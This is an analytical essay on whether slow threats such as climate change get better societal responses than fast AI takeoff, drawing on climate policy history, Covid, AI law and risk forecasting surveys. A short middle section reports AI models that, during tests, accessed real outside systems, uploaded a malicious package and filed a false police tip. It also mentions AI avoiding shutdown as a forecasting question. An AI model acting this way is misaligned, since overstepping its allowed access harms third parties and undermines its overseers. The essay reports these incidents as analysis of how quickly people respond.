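If we count from 1979 instead of 1965, governments took 13 years to agree on a climate convention, the same time they took to agree on the Montreal Protocol. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, a 1979 report by Charney, Arakawa and colleagues for the US National Academy of Sciences, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. They thought the ocean might delay the warming by decades, so that people would see no clear sign of it until a substantial change was already inevitable. The foreword warned that "wait-and-see" could mean waiting too long.

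Charney's group based its warning on calculations. The IPCC didn't report a human "fingerprint" in the observed climate until 1995, three years after the convention was adopted. Governments that had insisted on seeing damage before acting would have lost those years and more.

Diplomats can write a treaty quickly when governments want one. Princeton SPIA's *Climate Change Timeline Summary* dates the first expert call for an international framework to 1985, the start of negotiations to 1991 and the American signature to 1992. Negotiations therefore began six years after the call and took about a year.

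The convention did much less than the Montreal Protocol. As AIP notes, the United States blocked calls for serious action in 1992. Fossil-fuel companies and other industries had formed a coalition in 1989 to persuade the public that the science was too uncertain to justify action. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets for industrialised countries, but the US Senate rejected it in advance and it took effect only in 2005. Talks in Copenhagen in 2009 failed to produce a binding agreement. In Paris in 2015, nearly every country promised to cut emissions, each choosing its own target.

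Countries were then supposed to improve their targets every five years. Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, said in 2025 that they had made three attempts and "each time they have landed off target", according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming*. These attempts still achieved something. The same UNEP report credits the Paris Agreement with a "pivotal" part in lowering projected warming, as Carbon Brief reported. In the simple model of repeated attempts, they would count as three failures, because the model assumes that each attempt either works completely or achieves nothing.

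### How much the response has lowered projected warming

Popular accounts tend to exaggerate how much policy and technology have reduced expected warming because they start from RCP8.5, a scenario in which coal use grows fivefold and emissions triple by 2100. Its warming is 1.7°C higher than that of the new middle scenario for climate research. But RCP8.5 was always meant as a worst case, near the 90th percentile of what researchers expected without new climate policy. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster prefer to start from the average of the scenarios without new climate policy, which is about 3.5°C by 2100. The middle scenario now gives 2.8°C, so they credit policy and technology with a reduction of about 0.7°C.

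They stress that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. Still, their starting point seems fairer, and it matches the International Energy Agency's projections before the Paris talks. It also suggests that some of the improvement Halstead describes, from 4°C to 2.7°C, probably came from correcting forecasts that had been too gloomy. Dawn also uses a figure of about 4°C for the time of the Paris Agreement.

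Separating policy from technology is harder, because policy helped to make the technology cheap. Bell Labs developed early solar cells in the 1950s, and the US government paid for more research in the 1970s. German and Japanese subsidies came much later, followed by huge Chinese investment. According to AIP's chronology, solar and wind power became competitive with fossil fuels in some regions around 2016. Solar power therefore took about sixty years to get from the laboratory to the market, and most of the people who paid for the early work weren't thinking about climate change. Since Paris, deployment has outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts, according to the UNEP summary on Desdemona Despair.

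All the improvement came in about the first six of the eleven years since the Paris Agreement. In 2015, Climate Action Tracker projected 3.6°C of warming under current policies. Its projection fell to 2.7°C by 2021, dipped to 2.6°C in 2025 and returned to 2.7°C in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). The latest rise comes mostly from better data, but the update also finds that reversals in some countries, including the United States and Canada, have offset progress in others for five years.

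Emissions may be close to a peak. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil fuels will release 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this year, 0.4% less than last year, partly because the Iran conflict disrupted oil supplies. Including deforestation and other changes in land use, the total is 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion. That total has grown by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, but emissions won't fall for good until they meet more than all of that growth.

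The response to climate change has taken 61 years, counting from 1965, and isn't finished. Its results also depend on what happens next. Hausfather and colleagues find that if the middle scenario continues beyond 2100, warming reaches about 3.7°C by 2150. In their high scenario, governments abandon recent policies and clean energy spreads more slowly, and by 2150 the world is about as warm as it would have been under RCP8.5.

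### Covid-19

Covid shows how quickly societies can act once people are dying. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, Moderna settled on a vaccine design two days later, and Britain began mass vaccination on 8 December. Experts had expected a Covid vaccine to take at least two years, and earlier vaccines had typically taken decades. Ord puts the previous record at ten years, though others cite the mumps vaccine, which took about four years in the 1960s. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022) that the vaccines prevented about 14 million deaths in their first year of use, based on officially recorded Covid deaths, or nearly 20 million after accounting for deaths missing from official figures.

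The eleven months it took to develop COVID-19 vaccines is misleadingly short because it excludes earlier research. Scientists had worked on messenger RNA vaccines for decades and had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003. They would have needed much longer for an unfamiliar kind of virus. Even at this record speed, the vaccines came too late for many people. Ord puts the pandemic's death toll at more than 25 million.

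Political unity faded while the pandemic was still going on. In *The Precipice*, Ord had expected people to put aside their quarrels when faced with a clear and present danger. He now thinks a crisis brings a few months of cooperation before people divide along the usual national and party lines.

He also found the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control weaker than their reputations. One explanation he has heard is that they could have managed such a crisis a generation ago, but lost the skill over decades of not needing it. If so, a long quiet period before a disaster can make the response worse. Governments could use the time to practise, but they face little pressure to do so.

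Ord reports that spending on defences against the next pandemic has been weak. World Health Organization member states adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the COVID-19 outbreak. Even with the disease fresh in mind, these governments moved much more slowly to prevent deaths in later years than they had to prevent deaths in 2020.

### Laws on AI

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in April 2021. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its first bans took effect six months later. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside products covered by other safety laws. In July 2026 an amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU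 Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even the earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal.

AI has changed a lot in that time. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models. The first postponement lasts 16 months. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every three and a half months, as METR estimates, it would grow about 24-fold over those 16 months.

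The delay matters less for existential risk than it may seem, because the postponed duties mainly protect people from unfair or unsafe decisions in areas like hiring and policing. Since August 2025, separate rules have required companies to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Chatonsky (2026) writes in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* that there is no mandatory safety testing before deployment. This is true of most countries but too pessimistic about Europe.

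The amendment also contained a much quicker response, a ban on apps that use AI to make fake nude pictures of people. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment took effect. The harm had identifiable victims, and almost nobody would defend it in public.

### Incidents and company responses

AI companies can respond within days, but only to problems they have found. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

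In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but Anthropic took two months to find and report it. They called the delay "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

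Two months is a very short time in the history of climate policy, but it would be a third of the time available to respond during a six-month AI takeoff.

Warning shots don't always change policy. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, discusses a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many people saw it as a warning about what AI systems can do without supervision. The campaigner recognised the pattern from climate disasters. People were shocked, then they were reassured that this had only been a test with the safeguards off, and then the news moved on. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the Pakistan floods of 2022 did not lead to changes in proportion to the problem. It seems that this year's European heat won't either, though it killed more than 50,000 people by Climate Action Tracker's account.

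The essay uses an explanation from the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change needs a popular movement and a stock of ready ideas as well as a crisis. AI policy has plenty of ideas but not yet much of a movement. Krznaric's explanation is plausible for climate politics, where school strikes and lawsuits seem to have helped. It fits Covid less well, since governments closed schools and paid for vaccines without waiting for a popular movement.

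### Proposals to slow AI down

Everything beyond these laws and company decisions is still a proposal. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before going past each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's report, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They proposed measuring ability by perplexity, the text-prediction score that OpenAI had just published.

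Four days later, Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that companies could easily game the measure and that a limit on perplexity would push them to seek gains from reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't capture. These objections are serious, and the reply came fast by the standards of arms control. But neither company has agreed to stop at any particular point, and a limit that only two companies accepted might not hold for long.

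Britain made its proposal on the same day that OpenAI's leaders made theirs. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that the government will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Unless countries add enforceable limits, a compact signed that year will resemble the 1992 climate convention more than the Montreal Protocol.

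Chatonsky argues that the world has spent forty years building an enormous response to climate change and has built almost nothing comparable for AI. He wants an intergovernmental panel on AI to publish an assessment perhaps every six months, because the IPCC's cycle of several years would be far too slow for AI. The UN created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it reports once a year.

His comparison is a little unfair to AI policy, which is much younger. Governments had done essentially nothing about carbon dioxide three years after the 1965 warning. Three years after the 2023 statement on extinction, Europe has a law in force and the leading companies are arguing about how to measure a limit. AI is getting a faster response in calendar time, but whether it is fast enough depends on how quickly AI improves.

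### Do slow threats get a better response?

People who find slow threats reassuring usually assume that someone will use the time. There is some psychological evidence against this.

In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (2007), John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney tested educated adults' understanding of problems that accumulate. They gave about 200 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a short, non-technical summary of climate science, which explained that people were emitting about twice as much carbon dioxide as the oceans and plants removed. In one version, the students saw a graph in which the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose gradually to 400 parts per million and levelled off by 2100. They had to sketch the emissions and removals that would produce it.

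The atmosphere works like a bath, where the water stops rising only when it drains as fast as it runs in. For the concentration to level off, emissions must fall until they equal removals. But 84% of the students drew curves that broke this rule, and nearly two-thirds had emissions staying above removals after the concentration levelled off. About 60% of the students had degrees in science, engineering or mathematics. Many seem to have assumed that the emissions curve should look like the concentration curve, so that level emissions would give a level concentration.

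Someone who makes this mistake will think there is plenty of time. If carbon dioxide emissions levelled off at 43 billion tonnes a year, they would think the problem had been solved, even though the concentration in the atmosphere would keep rising by two or three parts per million every year.

The experiment is limited because sketching graphs is an unusual task, and people do better with some other formats. Varun Dutt and Cleotilde Gonzalez found in *Decisions from experience reduce misconceptions about climate change* (2012) that people made fewer such errors after practising with a simulation. Misunderstanding also does not always prevent action. Governments banned CFCs, which accumulate in the same way as carbon dioxide, although few voters could have correctly drawn a graph of that accumulation either.

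The psychologist Daniel Gilbert offered a broader explanation in a 2006 essay for the *Los Angeles Times*. He argued that the human brain reacts strongly to threats that come from an enemy, offend our morals, are about to happen or arrive suddenly, and that climate change has none of these features. He observed that people accept gradual changes they would never tolerate overnight. Los Angeles traffic had become far worse over several decades and residents only grumbled, but he thought there would have been an uproar if it had happened in a day.

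In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Frances Moore and colleagues compared more than two billion Twitter posts with local temperatures in the United States. People posted less about unusual temperatures after these had recurred for a few years, and they seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of the past two to eight years. If so, the climate could warm for a century without people ever finding the weather very unusual.

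That study measures what people remark on, not what they will support. Gilbert's essay was an argument rather than an experiment, and gradualness is only one of his four points. Ozone loss was also gradual, but it threatened people with skin cancer and was easy to blame on spray cans. The fake-nudes ban fits Gilbert's account well because it targeted a deliberate, offensive harm that was already happening.

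People misjudge fast threats as well. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that most people badly underestimate exponential growth, so a threat that doubles every few months can look harmless until quite late. Joris Lammers and colleagues found in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020) that Americans underestimated the growth of the virus early in the pandemic, and that those who learned to avoid the mistake were more willing to support restrictions.

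Societies have used several long lead times well. In 1998, four years after astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter, NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. It reached that goal in a little over ten years, and in 2022 it deliberately changed the path of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. NASA did not need a deadly impact to prompt this work, but the work was cheap and no industry lobbied against it.

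The response to the millennium bug also succeeded, despite a late start. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers had warned about this since the 1970s, but most organisations began repairs only in the second half of the 1990s. They still finished nearly all the important ones in time. The delay mattered little because the repairs took only a few years and everyone knew the deadline.

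These cases are too few, and differ in too many ways besides speed, to support a general rule that slower threats get better responses. Ozone depletion and climate change were similarly slow, and the cost of the remedy seems to explain most of the difference in how societies responded. Extra time helped when the remedy was affordable and somebody was responsible for applying it. Cheap solar power means that climate change increasingly meets the first condition. The danger from AI has no fixed date, as the Y2K bug did, and nobody has shown that the remedy is affordable.

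### Could AI shorten the response?

AI might speed up the response to a threat as well as the threat itself. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue for this in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), and want people to speed up the development of AI that helps with forecasting, negotiation and safety research so that it arrives before the most dangerous systems do. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree that people can leave some problems for later AI to help with, but argue that others will arrive before that help does or will need institutions that take years to build.

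How much time AI could save depends on which stage is slow. Moderna needed two days to design its Covid vaccine and most of a year to test and manufacture it, so designing it faster would have saved almost no time. Governments took 13 years to agree on limits for ozone-depleting chemicals and about seven more to bring them under control. If AI had sped up those seven years of practical work tenfold, the whole response would still have taken nearly 14 years. Drafting treaties faster wouldn't have saved much time on climate change either, because the formal talks took only about a year.

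AI might also help with agreement by making compliance easier to check. Governments and companies may accept limits on AI more readily if they can see whether their rivals are cheating. Some responses don't need an agreement. A hospital that keeps paper records in case its AI fails doesn't need another country's permission. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI, a research organisation, who want societies to adapt to advanced AI as well as control who builds it, because control becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. The essay's author regrets that climate campaigners neglected adaptation for years because it sounded like surrender.

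Progress in AI can also reduce the warning people get of new dangers. Ord points out that biologists knew the structures of about 50,000 proteins when he wrote *The Precipice*, and that the AI system AlphaFold then predicted the structures of 200 million. He warns that such rapid progress in biology may create dangers faster, leaving less time to foresee them and respond.

Faster detection is the most plausible way to shorten the response time. A system that read every action an AI agent took could probably have flagged the false police tip within minutes instead of two months, and engineers can install such a system without a treaty. It would be much less useful if the monitoring AI shared the faults of the AI it monitored, since one flaw could then disable both.

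## Working the difference in speed into the risk estimates

Forecasters have often already allowed for how people will respond when they publish a risk estimate for climate change or AI. In those cases, a reader who lowers the climate estimate because they expect people to respond in time, or raises the AI estimate because they expect people to respond too late, would count the same response twice.

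### Does the estimate already assume a response?

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* allow for substantial efforts to reduce the risks as they grow. He writes that they would have been much higher under business as usual, with people worrying and spending no more than they did when he wrote. He compares the century to Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun. Humanity was heading for a game with two bullets, but he thinks people will take one out before pulling the trigger, which would cut the total risk from one in three to one in six.

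Ord makes this allowance for his estimates in general, so it covers climate change too. A reader who lowers his 1 in 1,000 because warming leaves time to act is counting the response twice. A reader who expects a different response can still change the figure, but should replace Ord's assumption instead of adding to it. If Ord assumed that people would remove half of a risk and the reader expects them to remove three-quarters, the figure should fall by half, not by three-quarters, because the share of the risk that remains drops from a half to a quarter.

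McAleese suggests that a superintelligent AI built before anyone had researched how to give it the right goals might have a 90% chance or more of causing an existential catastrophe. Ord's business-as-usual case is much less severe, since some people were already doing this research in 2020 and AI may not become superintelligent this century. Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2020 that his 10% estimate for AI combines a chance of about 50% that AI surpasses human intelligence this century with a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. His business-as-usual estimate of one in three covers all existential risks, so the AI risk within it can't be higher than that. The response he expects has therefore lowered his AI estimate by at most a factor of slightly more than three.

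Surveys usually ask how likely something is to happen, so the answers reflect whatever laws and inventions respondents expect. This sometimes shows when people revise their estimates. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that 11 people worried about AI debated it with 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Six of the worried group lowered their risk estimates, and three of those six cited growing attention to AI from policymakers and the public. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also already expect some government action, with the median expert giving a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030.

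Other estimates leave out the response, usually signaled by phrases like "if current trends continue" or "without intervention". Halstead's argument about direct extinction includes some responses but not others. Its worst case, in which people burn all the recoverable fossil fuel, assumes that climate policy fails completely, while its argument about food relies on farmers adapting. It would be fair to lower the worst-case estimate to account for future policy, but the estimated risk is already very low.

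Ord's risk estimates are too rough to justify small adjustments. His figures for AI and climate are both powers of ten, and a commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that his stated error of a factor of three is about what rounding to the nearest power of ten would produce. Changing the climate figure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,500 because climate policy has improved a little would imply more precision than the original figure has.

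### Splitting each risk into three parts

It is easier to see what speed does if one writes the risk as a product:

extinction risk = chance that the dangerous process begins × chance that the response fails × chance that the failure kills everyone

For climate change, the dangerous process is one that would eventually cause extreme warming if nobody did more to stop it. For AI, it is the development of systems that could overpower people and would have reasons to do so. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

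| Threat | Process begins | Response fails | Failure kills everyone | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, fast takeoff | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| AI, slow takeoff | 50% | 8% | 50% | 2% |
| Climate change | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Climate change with no response | 20% | 100% | 5% | 1% |

A slower takeoff mainly lowers the chance that the response fails. Here that chance falls from 80% to 8%, which is a large reduction to attribute to extra time. Even a 10% chance of a common-cause failure would keep it above 8%.

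Climate change and slow-takeoff AI have almost the same chance of a failed response in this table, yet the AI risk is 20 times higher. The whole difference arises because warming is less likely to start a deadly process and much less likely to kill everyone. Even if nobody responded to climate change, its risk would be only half that of slow-takeoff AI.

Halstead's low figure has the same structure, because the fuel supply limits the first part and habitable cooler regions limit the third, whether or not governments act in time. Someone who thinks climate policy is hopeless should therefore expect far more suffering than Halstead does, but not a much higher chance of direct extinction.

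Speed can affect the other two parts too. One participant in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues argued that if AI progress is smooth, no system will be far ahead of the others. A superintelligent AI might then be unable to hack into military computers, because many slightly weaker systems would have an interest in stopping it. In that case, a slow takeoff would make a dangerous process less likely to get going, even if people did nothing. One of the sceptics thought that an AI would need a long time to kill everyone, which would lower the chance that a failed response ends in extinction.

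### A worked example

Suppose, again purely for illustration, that the risk of extinction from AI is 20% with a fast takeoff and 2% with a slow one. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, the total risk is

p × 20% + (1 − p) × 2%

The table compares this with a climate risk of 0.1%.

| Probability of fast takeoff | AI risk | AI risk ÷ climate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 20 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 38 |
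| 50% | 11% | 110 |
| 90% | 18.2% | 182 |

Someone who goes from 50% confidence to certainty that takeoff will be slow should cut their estimate of AI risk by a factor of 5.5. Even after that large change in belief, AI would still be 20 times as dangerous as climate change.

For the AI and climate estimates to be equal, the risk from a slow takeoff has to fall to about 0.1%, and a fast takeoff has to be almost impossible. Even if a slow takeoff were perfectly safe, a 10% chance of a fast one would leave a total risk of 2%. That chance would have to be 0.5% or less for AI to be no more dangerous than climate change. People who use these inputs and want to defend equal estimates should therefore spend most of their effort on why a slow takeoff would be safe. Slowness is only part of that argument, because people might have years of warning during a gradual loss of control and fail to use it.

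A sceptic might put the risk at 1% with a fast takeoff and 0.02% with a slow one. With a 10% chance of a fast takeoff, the total is about 0.12%, which happens to match the median sceptic's final estimate in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. AI and climate change would then be about equally dangerous, and their ranking would depend on the speed of takeoff. If a slow takeoff were certain, climate change would be five times as dangerous as AI. If the chance of a fast one were 50%, AI would be five times as dangerous as climate change. But many people who are this sceptical about AI also doubt that warming could cause extinction. If the sceptic puts the climate risk at Halstead's 1 in 100,000, AI is 20 times as dangerous even with a slow takeoff, as it was with the original inputs.

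Counting climate risk over a longer period narrows the gap. If the climate risk of 0.1% covers one century and stays the same for five, it adds up to about 0.5%, and slow-takeoff AI is only four times as dangerous. The two risks would be equal after about 20 centuries. But this comparison makes climate change look worse relative to AI, because it assumes that warming stays equally dangerous throughout, although fossil fuel would run out, and that AI poses no risk after the first century. If AI also remained as dangerous every century, the ratio would hardly change from its one-century value.

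Readers who try this themselves need a value for p, and some published figures are easy to mistake for it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 23% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 is the panellists' estimate of what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. The institute revised its report after critics pointed out that this differs from the probability of rapid progress. Davidson and Houlden's 60% for three years of progress in less than one year is closer to p, but that much progress might not take AI from human level to far beyond it.

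### How forecasters change their estimates when progress is faster

The institute's 2026 survey allows the most direct check on these invented numbers. In May and June it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The panel answered separately for slow and rapid progress up to 2030. These are the median experts' answers:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
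|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed on the timing argument, that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

The fivefold difference probably overstates the effect of time alone. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work. More capable systems are more likely to start something dangerous, and people would live with them for more of the century. The scenarios are also defined by how good AI is in 2030 rather than how long takeoff lasts, so a world with a sudden takeoff in 2045 could count as slow. The estimates also cover a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which is far less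 severe than extinction.

The median expert on the same panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Some forecasters thought such warnings would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, which is one reason the panel disagreed about how likely that larger catastrophe was.

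### Does takeoff speed explain why forecasters disagree?

Forecasters' estimates differ from one another far more than the panel's answers change with speed. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. For extinction from all causes, experts said 6% and superforecasters said 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had changed the other's views much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

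The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when they assumed that human-level or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Part of the disagreement was therefore about when such AI would arrive, which is a separate question from takeoff speed. The experts' estimates would presumably have risen too under the same assumption.

METR (2025) and the institute asked about speed more directly in a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters. The experts gave a 20% chance, and the superforecasters 8%, that AI progress would accelerate threefold, meaning that a two-year period before 2029 would contain as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5%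 and the experts' was above 18%.

Both groups then gave new estimates on the assumption that the acceleration had happened. They raised their estimates by similar proportions, and the gap between them remained even for a tenfold acceleration. It should have narrowed if takeoff speed were their main disagreement. Many superforecasters thought that physical obstacles and human intervention would prevent the worst results however fast AI improved. The survey is the best test so far of whether speed explains the disagreement, and speed seems to explain little of it. However, with 18 participants the estimates are imprecise, and none of the events was extinction.

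In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the sceptics and the worried group started even further apart. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a comfortable but permanent loss of human power would not count. The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much experts in general disagree.

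One question, on something close to a fast takeoff, was whether the computing power needed to match the best AI results in some major field would fall a hundredfold within a single month by 2030. Nearly everyone agreed that such a fall would be a bad sign, and the median worried participant gave it a 16.5% chance. But learning the answer would be expected to remove only about 1.4% of the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant. Even the best question in the study, on whether AI would prove able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, would be expected to remove only about 5%.

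Participants disagreed about whether some kinds of speed mean more risk or less. Ten thought the risk would be higher if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, eight thought it would be lower, and four saw no difference. Those who expected less risk reasoned that people must have learned to control AI if they could get that much useful work out of it.

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main disagreements, which fit the three-part split quite well. Two of them, how soon AI will far exceed human ability and how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, concern whether a dangerous process begins. The third is how well society will respond, and the fourth is whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. Speed also came up in the debate, as the time from the first sign of danger to a possible extinction, but the study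 didn't separately measure how much it contributed to the disagreement.

The time horizon explained more of the disagreement, much of which was about when AI will go badly rather than whether it will. For a broader set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or a large fall in human well-being, the worried group gave a 35% chance before 2100 and the sceptics 7.6%. Over the next thousand years, the totals were 40% and 30%. The sceptics put much of their risk after 2200, and their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

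The two groups' track records might show which to trust. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%, but AI reached it that year. Both groups were too optimistic about some climate technologies. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

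These errors suggest that forecasters overestimated both the time left before powerful AI arrives and the speed of the technical response to warming. But the forecasters who were more accurate on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the others, so the errors don't show that the gloomier forecasters are right about extinction.

### Probability and priority

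A threat's priority depends on how much an extra year of work or an extra million dollars would reduce the harm, so a less likely threat that is cheap to reduce can deserve money before a more likely one that nobody knows how to reduce. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that Ord's figures are mainly about the scale of each risk, and contain little information about how easy it is to reduce or how many people already work on it.

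A risk estimate that assumes people will respond to the threat depends on them doing so. If governments took a low estimate for climate change as a reason to stop cutting emissions, that estimate would no longer apply.

Slow onset may lower the climate risk estimate, but it can also be a reason to act early, because emissions accumulate and the equipment that causes them lasts for decades. A large coal-fired power station emits roughly 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and can run for 40 years. A thousand of them would emit about 200 billion tonnes over their lifetimes, enough to warm the planet by nearly 0.1°C. Choosing an alternative before construction starts is usually much cheaper than closing a working station after ten years. Preventing the next tenth of a degree is therefore cheapest now, even though the last chance to prevent extinction from warming may be a century away.

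Halstead still thinks that someone looking for the most useful place to put extra effort should usually choose AI, pandemics or nuclear war. This is partly because the world already spends about $1 trillion a year on climate change, so another million dollars makes less difference there. Halstead says explicitly that this doesn't mean society as a whole should stop spending on climate.

People disagree about whether a short warning time makes work on AI more or less valuable. Those who think it makes the work more valuable give the usual argument for putting sudden dangers first, that if takeoff lasts only months, people may have to rely entirely on work they have already done. McAleese adds that safety research becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the kind of system that will matter.

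However, a short warning time may mean that the work can't succeed. New institutions take years to build, and a research programme that needs a decade is worth little if takeoff comes in three years. McAleese also notes that the easiest discoveries may come first, and that adding many researchers quickly can make each less productive. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is nearly hopeless could reasonably devote all their effort to scenarios where people have time to use the results.

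The invented numbers from the three-part table show that this could go either way. Suppose a project would lower the chance of a failed response from 80% to 78% in a fast takeoff, and from 8% to 4% in a slow one. It would then reduce the risk of extinction by half a percentage point in the fast case and a whole point in the slow one. Most of the project's expected benefit would come from the slow case unless the probability of a fast takeoff were above two-thirds. A project that prepared emergency shutdown procedures might instead reduce the risk more in a fast takeoff.

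Davidson's reason for leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until later is also a reason to prepare for a fast takeoff first, provided the preparations can be finished in time.
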